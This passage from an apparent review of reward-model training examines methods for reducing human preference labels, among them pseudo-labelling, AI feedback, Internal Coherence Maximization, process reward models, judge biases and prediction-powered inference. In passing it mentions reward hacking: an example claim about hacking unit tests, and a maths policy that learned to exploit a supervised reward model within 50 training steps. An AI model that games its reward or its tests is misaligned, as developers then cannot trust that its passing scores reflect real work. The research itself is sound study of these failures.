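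A human label correcting one of the pseudo-labelled pairs would produce a gradient of at least 0.95 in the opposite direction. But SURF may never query that pair, because it picks queries by disagreement among three reward models, and all three may share the mistake. Training the policy on the same reward makes the problem worse, because the policy then produces more of the behaviour that the reward wrongly favours, and so more such pairs to pseudo-label.

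### Pseudo-labels contain nothing new about the person

There is a more general objection to self-training. The software computes every pseudo-label from the human labels, the unlabelled clips and some random numbers. Anyone who already had the labels and the clips could compute the pseudo-labels too, so they reveal nothing further about what the person wants. In the notation of information theory,

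$$I(\text{preferences};\ \text{pseudo-labels} \mid \text{human labels},\ \text{unlabelled clips}) = 0$$

The clips don't add information about the person's preferences either, because those preferences affected the policy that produced the clips only through the reward model, which learned from the same labels. An AI label can add some, because the language model that gives it was trained on a great deal of text written by people.

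Self-training may still be useful. Many rewards fit a small set of labels, and unlabelled behaviour can help choose between them if it has some known connection to preference. Suppose a robot's clips fall into two clear groups, upright and fallen, with almost nothing in between. If people's verdicts usually change between the groups and not within them, the unlabelled clips show where the reward should change. But no number of unlabelled clips can confirm that assumption about people's verdicts.

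*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) argues that unlabelled inputs can help when the label causes the input. For example, somebody who means to write a 7 produces a certain shape, so a large pile of unlabelled digits falls into groups that match what the writers meant. But when the input causes the label, and whatever produces the inputs is unrelated to the rule that turns them into labels, more unlabelled inputs reveal nothing about the rule.

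Preferences look like the unfavourable case for using unlabelled data, since the two clips a person compares cause the verdict. A robot's early, clumsy movements don't reflect anyone's preferences. Written text can be an exception. People write and select answers because they think the answers are good, so a collection of carefully chosen answers contains some information about their preferences even without labels. Whether unlabelled data can help therefore depends on where they came from.

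### Nearly identical clips, opposite verdicts

Self-training often assumes that a small change to a clip shouldn't change the preference label. Consistency training enforces this by altering the input slightly and penalising the model if its prediction changes. Kang, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *STRAPPER* that preferences often violate this assumption, a problem they call the similarity trap.

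Their example is a self-driving car. In one clip, the car drives straight. In a second, it drives just as straight but fails to avoid a pedestrian. In a third, it weaves but avoids the pedestrian. People prefer the first clip to the third, and the third to the second. Suppose each clip has 50 moments, each worth 1 for driving straight, 0.5 for weaving and −100 for hitting someone. The first two clips have 49 moments in common, but the first totals 50 and the second −51, while the weaving car totals 25. A model trained to treat the two straight-driving clips alike would get at least one of the comparisons with the weaving car wrong.

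Earlier theory about image recognition showed that self-training can correct its own wrong labels under certain conditions. One condition is separation, where very similar inputs rarely belong in different classes. For example, a photo of a cat with a few pixels changed is still a photo of a cat. Kang and colleagues point out that separation fails for preferences whenever a single moment can determine which option is preferred.

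Kang and colleagues tested four kinds of self-training on top of PEBBLE, with 100 to 2,000 simulated labels per task. Three used consistency training, which multiplied the robot's sensor readings by a random factor between 0.995 and 1.005. On two walking tasks, all four improved on PEBBLE, and the consistency methods did at least as well as plain pseudo-labelling. On two robot-arm tasks, opening a window and pressing a button, the consistency methods did badly. Kang and colleagues suggest that an arm has to be precise when it touches an object, so a tiny difference can decide whether it succeeds.

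The problem also compounds. A reward model that hasn't yet learned about pedestrians will give the two straight-driving clips about even odds, and a model trained on that 50–50 label is even less likely to learn to recognize the moment that matters. Kang and colleagues cite research showing that self-training tends to help most where a model already does well, so its accuracy on hard pairs falls further behind.

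Their remedy, called peer regularisation, discourages the model from giving random pairs the same answer. For each pair, the software also takes the label of a different, randomly chosen pair and subtracts the loss for that mismatched label. To see the effect, suppose that half of all labels favour the first clip. For a pair whose pseudo-label gives the first clip a probability q, and whose current prediction is p, the average loss is then

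$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)+\tfrac12\ln p+\tfrac12\ln(1-p) = -\left(q-\tfrac12\right)g$$

where g is the gap between the two scores. The force is now q − ½ and no longer fades as p rises. A pseudo-label of 0.95 keeps pushing with a force of 0.45, however confident the model has become. That matches a theorem which Kang and colleagues cite, by which the best solution under this loss is always a fully confident one.

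Peer regularisation makes the model more confident without ensuring that it is correct, because a wrong pseudo-label influences training as strongly as a correct one, and that influence doesn't weaken. In the experiments, adding peer regularisation made self-training match or beat SURF on the arm tasks but lowered performance on the walking tasks, which Kang and colleagues attribute to reduced exploration. In a separate test on one of the walking tasks, with increasingly unreliable labels, their method outperformed all the others, so the evidence on walking is mixed. Each result averages only three runs.

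### Labelling one response at a time

For language models, the largest supply of unlabelled text is single answers, collected to teach a model how to respond. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents SSPO, a method that scores each of these answers and labels it a winner if the score is above a threshold and a loser if it is below. SSPO has no separate reward model. The score is the average log-probability per token that the language model itself gives the answer, multiplied by a constant.

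The software estimates how the scores of the known winners and losers in the labelled pairs are distributed, then sets the threshold that would misclassify the fewest. It updates this threshold throughout training. Training relies almost entirely on the labelled pairs at first, then gradually shifts weight to the pseudo-labelled answers. This is meant to keep early mistakes from spreading, because the scores of winners and losers still overlap heavily at that stage.

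SSPO also differs from SURF by keeping every doubtful case. Its training signal is strongest for answers just above the threshold and weakens as the score rises, so it learns most from the answers whose pseudo-labels are least reliable. Lee and colleagues describe the signal as strong for answers far above the threshold, but their formula gives the reverse.

Lee and colleagues prove that if the scores of winners and losers are well separated, some threshold probably has every labelled loser below it and every labelled winner above it. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a 95% guarantee with 611 labelled pairs requires their averages to be about nine standard deviations apart. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues picked the better summary 71.4% of the time. If the scores of winners and losers were independent and followed such curves, that accuracy would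 correspond to a separation of about 0.8 standard deviations, and the best threshold would mislabel about a third of single answers. The theorem also covers only the labelled pairs, while SSPO applies the threshold to answers from a different collection.

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Lee and colleagues used 1% or 10% of the comparisons in UltraFeedback and added 20,786 single answers from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot dialogues. The table gives length-corrected win rates on a standard set of test prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

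| Starting model | Labelled pairs | Best other method | SSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 611 | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 6,113 | 19.1% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 611 | 14.9% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 6,113 | 16.7% | 20.7% |

With Mistral, SSPO did better with 611 labels than any other method with 6,113, but it had no advantage at 611 labels with Llama 3. On a second test, in which GPT-4 graded conversations out of 10, SSPO scored about the same as the best alternatives for both models.

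It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the pseudo-labels. The standard methods in the comparison made one pass over the 611 pairs in batches of 64, or about ten updates, whereas SSPO with Mistral made two passes and also trained on the UltraChat answers. Such answers can carry traces of preference. When asked how to sew on a button, the SSPO-trained model gave numbered steps and a list of supplies, much like an UltraChat answer to the same question. Lee and colleagues present this as a preference hidden in the unlabelled data. If so, the information came from whoever produced the good answers.

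A smaller experiment, in which the task was to prefer short words to long ones, raises the same question. Given ten correctly labelled pairs and 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSPO reached 84% accuracy, against 76% for the best alternative. Lee and colleagues then swapped the winner and loser in half of the labelled pairs, so that on average the labels gave no information about which word was better. SSPO still reached 76% with ten pairs, but only 66% with 50 and 56% with 100. The model can't have learned to prefer short words from those labels, though Lee and colleagues take the result as a sign of robustness to noise. The preference may have come from a leaning in the starting model or from the way the team chose its settings.

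### A separate set of pseudo-labels for each user

Another weakness of a threshold on single answers is that scores from ordinary preference training aren't comparable across prompts. In an example from *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the winner and loser score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold of 50 would label both answers to the first prompt winners and both answers to the second losers.

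PerSPL is a method for learning what individual users like, which makes labels especially scarce because one person's answers say little about another's taste. It works in rounds:

1. The reward model trains on each user's labelled pairs, with a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. In the example, this would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.
2. For each user, the software fits a rising curve that converts a score into the chance that the user would choose an answer with that score. It fits the curve only to that user's own labels.
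3. The software applies the curves to a shared pool of single answers. It keeps the confident verdicts, so the same answer can be a winner for one user and a loser for another.
4. A new reward model starts from random settings and trains on the labels and pseudo-labels together.

Because each round starts afresh, old mistakes can carry over only through the pseudo-labels. The centring penalty also assumes that every pair of answers has the same average quality, so an answer that narrowly loses to an excellent one gets a score below zero, even if it is better than the winning answer to another prompt.

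Xu and colleagues tested each part separately. The table shows how often the reward model picked the answer that a user preferred, for users whose labels were used in the main training. The HelpSteer2 users are simulated, and the Reddit users are 20 real people who compared summaries.

| Training | HelpSteer2, 50 labels per user | Reddit, 100 labels per user | Reddit, 150 labels per user |
|---|---|---|---|
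| Labels only | 70.9% | 69.5% | 69.0% |
| Labels and centring | 70.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Labels and pseudo-labels | 66.5% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| Labels, centring and pseudo-labels | 71.6% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

Pseudo-labels made the reward model clearly worse without centring, but with it they raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points over labels alone. This gave PerSPL the highest average accuracy among the eight methods compared, though the gain is small for a pool of 50,000 answers for HelpSteer2 and about 150,000 for Reddit. PerSPL also builds on the internal features of an existing reward model, so much of its information about what people generally like comes from other people's labels.

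The benefit also depended on where the pool came from. In a test with simulated users and a fifth of the labels flipped, pseudo-labels added 3.2 points when the pool came from the same language models as the labelled answers, but only 0.7 points when it came entirely from other language models.

### Learning what happens next

Unlabelled experience can also help without pseudo-labels. Each step of a robot's practice shows what an action led to, which is new information about the world, though not about what the person wants. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people judge outcomes more than individual movements. If so, a reward model that can predict outcomes should need fewer labels to learn which ones people like.

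REED trains part of the reward model on a prediction task. One network turns the robot's state and action into a list of numbers, and another uses that list to predict a similar list for the next state. This training uses all of the robot's experience. A single simple layer on top of the first network's list then learns the reward from the labelled pairs. REED never uses its own predictions about preferences as labels, so it can't reinforce its mistakes about what the person prefers the way self-training can.

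Metcalf and colleagues tried two versions of the prediction task. The matching version requires the predicted summary to be close to the real one. The contrastive version also requires it to be closer to the true next state than to other states. All labels were simulated, and a score of 1 means performance equal to training on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | REED, matching | REED, contrastive |
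|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Four-legged walking | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | failed | 0.49 |
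| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | failed | 0.65 |
| Sweeping | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | failed | 0.21 |
| Sweeping | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | failed | 0.47 |

Both versions of REED beat SURF in most of the walking and running tests. The paper claims that REED does as well as PEBBLE with a tenth of the labels, but these figures support that only for the matching version on four-legged walking, where it scored 0.65 with 50 labels and PEBBLE scored 0.56 with 500. On two-legged walking and running, REED with 50 labels scored lower than PEBBLE with 500. To test whether any extra training task would have helped as much, the team instead trained the reward model to recognise altered versions of the same image. With 50 labels on two-legged walking, this barely changed the score.

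The matching version failed on the arm tasks because one state of an arm looks much like the next. The network learned to give every state the same summary, which made its predictions perfect but meant the reward model could not tell states apart. The contrastive version avoids this because it is trained to distinguish states. Even so, its advantage over SURF disappeared on the arm tasks, except on the button-pressing task with 2,500 labels. Metcalf and colleagues note that REED and pseudo-labelling can be combined, but that harder tasks still need many labels.

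## Can another model's judgements replace human labels altogether?

Unlike a pseudo-label, an AI label can add information about what people want, such as a preference for courteous answers over rude ones. The language model that gives the label has learned from reviews, complaints, advice and arguments about what makes a good answer, written by people who never labelled anything for the project. Whether an AI label can replace a human label depends on how closely the preferences in that text match those of the people the system is meant to serve.

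### Asking an existing model

Anthropic introduced training on AI labels in 2022, an approach that became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared it with human feedback on summarising, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and found that the two performed about equally well. In the paper's first version, *RLAIF*, human evaluators preferred the summaries from either method to those of the starting model about 70% of the time, so this result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

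The labelling model didn't have to be larger than the policy. Training improved the policy even when the labelling model was the exact model the policy started from. This is possible if a model can recognise the better of two answers more reliably than it can write one. Lee and colleagues also left out the reward model and had the language model score each response during training, which worked better still. According to Lambert, developers now use the same kind of judge to evaluate models and to grade answers against written rubrics where no program can check them.

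However, an existing chatbot has usually already been trained on human preferences. Its labels then pass on judgements that people made for an earlier project, so using them reduces the number of new human labels needed but doesn't show that a developer could do without human labels altogether.

### Labels that have to fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* by starting from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained on human preferences. Asking such a model which response is better often works no better than guessing. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), developed mainly at Anthropic, instead searches for a whole set of labels that support one another.

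The paper illustrates this with four claims, each of which needs the label "true" or "false":

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating a program's automatic checks) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

ICM measures how well each label can be predicted from the others, which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. The software shows the model three of the claims with their labels, then the fourth claim, and records the probability that the model gives to the fourth label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

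$$\text{mutual predictability} = \sum_i \ln P(\text{label}_i \mid \text{claim}_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims})$$

A consistency rule forbids contradictions. If A is more harmless than B, then B can't be more harmless than A. The total score is

$$\alpha \times \text{mutual predictability} - \text{contradictions}$$

where α was normally 50 at the start. Here are four possible sets of labels, with probabilities invented for illustration. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

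| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −241 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The third row mixes two opposite rules, so its labels are hard to predict from one another. The second row applies one wrong rule consistently. It scores lower than the first row only because the pretrained model has learned from human text that people associate "harmless" with honesty and not with lying, which is how information about human values gets into the labels.

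The last row has the highest score despite its contradictions, because "true" is very easy to predict when every other label is "true". Wen and colleagues found that raising the score alone left many contradictions, so their software also repairs them directly. When they removed the consistency rule in a test on chatbot answers, the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label.

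*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) interprets methods like ICM as favoring labels with a short description. With the probabilities in the table, a code based on the model's predictions would need about 0.6 bits for the first row and 6.9 for the third. But the code is short only for rules that the pretrained model predicts easily, and a person's preference may not be one of them.

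### The search

With 2,000 claims there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM has to search for a good one:

1. The software gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, or returns to one it has already labelled, and assigns the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, the software tries every consistent combination for that pair and keeps the highest-scoring one.
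4. If the total score rises, it keeps the change. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

Accepting some bad steps early helps the search escape from a poor start. With the paper's settings, the search has a 61% chance of accepting a step that lowers the score by 5 at the beginning, and a 2% chance by the thousandth step. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on one test fell only moderately, because the search could correct them later.

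The prompt has to hold every labelled example, which is impractical for long chatbot conversations. For those, the team split the data into parts, trained the model on all but one, and had it relabel the part left out. The software settled each contradiction in favour of the most confident prediction.

### How many human labels the unlabelled pairs replaced

Wen and colleagues first tested ICM on Alpaca, a public collection of chatbot answers, using a pretrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Training on ICM's labels gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for human labels and 65.2% for labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model. Each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. Training on ICM's labels therefore matched the majority vote better than training on single annotators' labels did, which is easier than beating careful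 human judgement.

The next experiment used the data that Anthropic uses for its own assistants, and compared reward models trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM with ones trained on 512 human labels. On RewardBench, ICM did better by 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model. Against 5,000 human labels, ICM was still slightly better with Haiku but worse with Sonnet. On the two hardest parts of the test, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while Sonnet with 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

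In the headline comparison, ICM had almost ten times as many pairs, so some of its lead comes from quantity. With 512 pairs, ICM scored 0.63 on Haiku and 0.74 on Sonnet. The reported leads imply that 512 human labels scored between 0.54 and 0.60 on Haiku and between 0.73 and 0.75 on Sonnet, depending on whether the leads are in points or relative percentages. With equal numbers of pairs, ICM was therefore ahead on Haiku, the weaker model, and about level on Sonnet, the stronger one.

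In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including one of ICM's original authors, examined which parts of ICM produce the gain. Across the datasets, just putting two randomly labelled examples in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking the pretrained model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within one percentage point of using correct labels. The examples evidently show the model what the task is, even when their labels carry no information.

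Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, together with the consistency rule, closed 83% to 100% of the gap, so ICM's more elaborate search adds little. Matching a few thousand human labels on these datasets is therefore easier than it sounds.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code and original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the software had labelled 256 examples. A developer without correct labels would not know to stop at the peak. They also found that the original TruthfulQA benchmark setup used the correct answers to decide which labels had to match, so the results on that benchmark weren't fully unsupervised.

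Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples raised accuracy by roughly another ten percentage points when the labels were correct. The simple unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size, but the Sonnet result fits their explanation that a model mostly learns which of its existing abilities to use from a small set of labels and can learn something new from a large one.

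### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues trained one assistant with each of their two Sonnet reward models, using 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning per assistant on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. One reward model had learned from ICM's labels and the other from human labels. The assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were of higher quality. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on the chat tasks.

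These scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, a larger model from the same company. In an earlier version of the experiment, Anthropic trained an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a preference model based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated it above the human-supervised one. The published comparisons thus show that assistants trained with one Anthropic reward model scored higher on another, which is weaker evidence than a preference among users.

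People still chose the prompts and wrote the sentence ICM had to judge, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". Wen and colleagues expect people will still have to write such principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

### Checking mathematics step by step

In mathematics, a pretrained model's knowledge can substitute well for human labels, because each step is objectively right or wrong. A process reward model scores every step of a solution, and training one normally requires experts to mark solutions line by line. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one without those marks.

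Their software inserts "correct" after each step up to some point and "incorrect" after the next step, then calculates the probability a language model assigns to those marks. It puts several marked solutions in one prompt, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. As in ICM, the joint score became misleadingly high when every solution had the same label, so the team added a correction. They then trained a reward model to place the first error where this score was high.

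On a set of olympiad problems, the reward model scored 42.7 out of 100 at finding the first error, compared with 29.4 when the same language model judged each solution separately. The score weights flawed and flawless solutions equally. When the reward model picked the best of eight solutions, 60.1% of its picks were correct. Nine supervised reward models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test hardly separates good reward models from mediocre ones.

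The reinforcement learning results are more informative. Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a supervised version of their reward model on human step labels, using the same design and solutions. A mathematics policy with 7 billion parameters learned to exploit the supervised version within 50 training steps, but completed its training against the unsupervised one. With a more general policy, both reward models eventually failed. The team has not fully explained the difference, but in this case doing without human labels made overoptimisation less severe. The underlying language model had already been instruction-tuned, but not on step labels.

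### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should be unable to do. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun, and created pairs of poems where only one poem in each pair contained the word "sun". That poem was always the right answer, but the instructions were only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than random guessing.

Searching for coherent labels can't recover this preference, because labels that always favour the sun poem are no more consistent than labels that always favour the other poem, or the one with better rhymes. The pretrained model has learned what people generally admire in poetry, and nothing in the unlabelled poems connects that to the sun.

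A person could convey the preference in one sentence or with a few labels. A rule that picks between two poems at random would agree with all eight human labels only once in 256 times.

A pretrained model can supply preferences that many people share and have written about, such as wanting answers to be accurate and polite. It may also supply the typical preferences of a group. The thesis *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* uses ICM to build examples of how different groups would answer survey questions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, apply ICM to benchmarks of moral judgement. But even if a model predicted every group's answers perfectly, a developer would still have to decide whose answers should count.

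Judgements about individual taste have to come from the individual. People also have to make the decisions that nobody has made yet, such as how much detail a new medical assistant should give a frightened patient. A language model can list the considerations and guess at a balance, but the people responsible for the assistant may want a different one.

### The wrong difference stands out

The poem test used a preference the model couldn't have known. A model can also know the right concept and still label by another one that stands out more. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with a range of methods that use no correct labels for the task. One method was to feed a model's predictions back to it as examples, which takes less compute than ICM. They did not test ICM itself.

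One dataset contained political statements, each labelled for truth and for political leaning. Even when prompted to judge truth, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than truth. In a set of mathematics problems, adding a note that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Changing the grammatical tense lowered accuracy by less than two points for most methods.

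Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, for which no answer is objectively correct. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, so their confidence didn't show which questions lacked a correct answer. A reward model trained on labels like these would learn a firm preference on questions where people are divided.

Canavan and colleagues warn that in a real project, where correct labels are missing, such a failure could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

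### Biases in AI judges

Commercial models used as judges have biases of their own, even when their instructions are clear. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured 12 such biases, starting with pairs of responses that people had already compared. To test for a bias towards longer responses, for example, they had a language model lengthen the worse response and shorten the better one while changing as little else as possible. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

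| Judge | Accuracy on the original pairs | Correct verdicts reversed, all biases | Reversed by length | Reversed by a claim that most people prefer the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 66.0% | 43.6% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 30.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | 83.0% | 11.4% | 15.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% | 38.2% | – |

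The last two are reward models, which score one response at a time, so their input never includes a claim about what most people prefer. Their accuracy on the original pairs was practically the same, so held-out accuracy would not have revealed that the second was twice as easy to mislead.

The judges all date from 2025 or earlier. Some of the reversals reflect instability more than bias. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the changes turned 384 correct verdicts wrong and 291 wrong verdicts correct, a net loss of about 2 percentage points over 4,504 pairs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they turned 1,087 correct verdicts wrong and 118 wrong verdicts correct, a net loss of more than 21 points.

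The test may also miss biases that most models share. After rewriting the responses, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair and discarded those where its judgement no longer matched the original human label. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed which response was better, but it would also have removed pairs in which the bias changed Gemini's judgement.

Another problem arises when the judge is related to the model it judges. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour their "student" models, which were trained on data the judges had generated. The bias was stronger for smaller students and on certain types of question, and especially hard to detect on subjective questions. A developer who uses the same family of models for both training labels and final grades may therefore see an improvement that people would not.

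That is a reason for caution about the Claude assistants, although the experiment didn't test for leakage. The Opus reward model may have favoured the assistant whose labels came from another Claude model. If the reward model had been trained on the same kind of human labels as the competing assistant, it could have favoured that assistant instead. Using human graders would have avoided both possible biases.

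### More labels, same bias

Suppose people care only about accuracy, but an AI judge also gives half a point for each extra unit of length. A reward model trained on the judge's labels will learn to reward length too, and more of those labels will only make its estimate of that bonus more precise.

The same thing happens with any bias that affects all the labels. If the reward model has to estimate the proper weight for length from n independent labels, its average squared error is roughly

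$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

where b is the judge's bias and s measures the random error in a single label. With b = 0.5 and s = 5, the error is 0.50 after 100 labels, 0.2525 after 10,000, and never below 0.25. Using several judges would reduce b only to the extent that their biases differ. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, likewise warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

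In this example, 101 human labels with the same random error and no bias would give a better estimate than any number of AI labels. Real people share biases too, including a preference for confident answers, so the advantage would usually be smaller. But where human and AI biases differ, a developer can use even a small set of human labels to find which way the AI labels are wrong and correct them.

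## How can a few human labels correct many machine labels?

A developer can measure an AI judge's bias by having people label some of the same pairs. Suppose every pair contains a long and a short answer of equal accuracy, and people choose the long one half the time. An AI judge biased towards length chooses the long one 70% of the time, so a reward model trained on 100,000 of the judge's labels learns to favour length. If people also label a random 100 of these pairs, the gap between their labels and the judge's shows how far to adjust the judge's other labels.

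### The debiased loss

The adjustment fits into the loss that trains the reward model. With N pairs that have AI labels and n pairs that have both kinds, the debiased loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labelled pairs}} \text{loss}(\text{AI label})\ +\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{pairs with both}} \left[\text{loss}(\text{human label}) - \text{loss}(\text{AI label})\right]$$

If people label a random sample of the pairs, the two averages of the AI loss cancel in expectation, leaving the loss that human labels on every pair would have given.

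In the example, the reward model learns only the probability P that the long answer wins. Here is the loss for two values of P, assuming for now that the 100 pairs are perfectly typical.

| | P = 0.5 | P = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the AI labels | 0.693 | 0.611 |
| Correction (human loss minus AI loss) | 0 | 0.169 |
| Debiased loss | 0.693 | 0.780 |

The AI labels alone favour 0.7, while the debiased loss is lowest at 0.5, which matches what people choose.

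A real sample won't match the full collection exactly. Suppose people choose the long answer in 54 of the 100 pairs and the judge chooses it in 73. The human labels alone would give an estimate of 54%. The correction is 54 − 73 = −19 points, which lowers the judge's 70% on the full collection to 51%. The sample contained too many pairs in which both people and the judge chose the long answer, and the subtraction removes the error this causes. It doesn't remove the error that comes from sampling too many or too few pairs on which people and the judge disagree.

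Suppose, for example, that the judge picks the long answer whenever people do, and in another 20% of pairs. The typical error below is the root mean square over many samples.

| Labels used | Average estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 AI labels | 70% | 20 points |
| 100 human labels | 50% | 5.0 points |
| Both, with the full correction | 50% | 4.0 points |
| Both, with the AI labels weighted at 0.71 | 50% | 3.8 points |

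A weight of 0 ignores the AI labels and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. Any weight leaves the estimate unbiased, so a developer can choose the weight that gives the least noise. The choice matters more with a poor judge. If the judge still picked the long answer 70% of the time but missed 5% of pairs in which people preferred it, the full correction would have a typical error of 5.1 points, slightly worse than ignoring the judge. The best weight would reduce that error to 4.5 points.

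### What each human label is then worth

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. With the best weight and unlimited AI labels, n human labels give as precise an average as

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

human labels would give on their own, where r is the correlation between human and AI labels on the same cases. In the example, r is 0.65, so 100 human labels do the work of 175.

When both answers in a pair are equally likely to win, as they are if the software shuffles their order, the correlation r is twice the agreement rate, minus one. The table uses this formula to convert correlations into agreement rates.

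| Correlation r | Agreement | Value of a human label, unlimited AI labels | Value with ten AI labels per human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5.26 | 3.79 |

Reducing the number of human labels needed tenfold would require a correlation of about 0.95 between machine and human labels, or agreement on more than 97% of pairs. The AI labels that Driss and colleagues added to the Arena data agreed with people 68% of the time. At that rate, even with an unlimited supply of AI labels, each human label would be only as informative as 1.15 human labels used alone.

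High agreement can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If a chatbot's replies are acceptable 95% of the time and a judge approves 95% of them at random, the judge agrees with people on 90.5% of replies and has no bias on average. But its verdicts have zero correlation with people's, and it saves no human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such cases exist at every level of agreement from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

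### A judge no better than the model it judges

That paper's main theorem concerns a developer who wants to know how often a new model's answers are right. People check a random sample of the answers, and a judge checks as many as the developer likes. If the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the new model is right, then r² is at most 0.5, so the judge can cut the number of human labels needed by at most half.

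A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and a judge grading those answers also makes 100 mistakes. The judge is most useful if all its mistakes are false alarms, so that it flags every wrong answer along with 100 right ones. Then r² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8. If the judge instead missed 50 wrong answers and raised 50 false alarms, r² would be 0.20 and each label would be worth 1.25. As the model and judge both approach perfect accuracy, the best case rises towards 2 but never exceeds it.

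The theorem covers any unbiased estimate computed only from right-or-wrong scores. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, though only for prediction-powered inference. The limit rises as the judge improves, reaching 2/ε for a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model. With a judge that makes half as many mistakes, each human label could be worth up to four human labels used without the judge.

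Tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbots' answers, measured how much of this saving was available in practice. On MMLU, one model's answers replaced the answer key in scoring another model. The value of a human label stayed below 2, and often well below it, except when the best judges assessed the much weaker Llama 2 (7 billion parameters). Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) as the judge, the value slightly exceeded 2 for a model about five points less accurate, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's.

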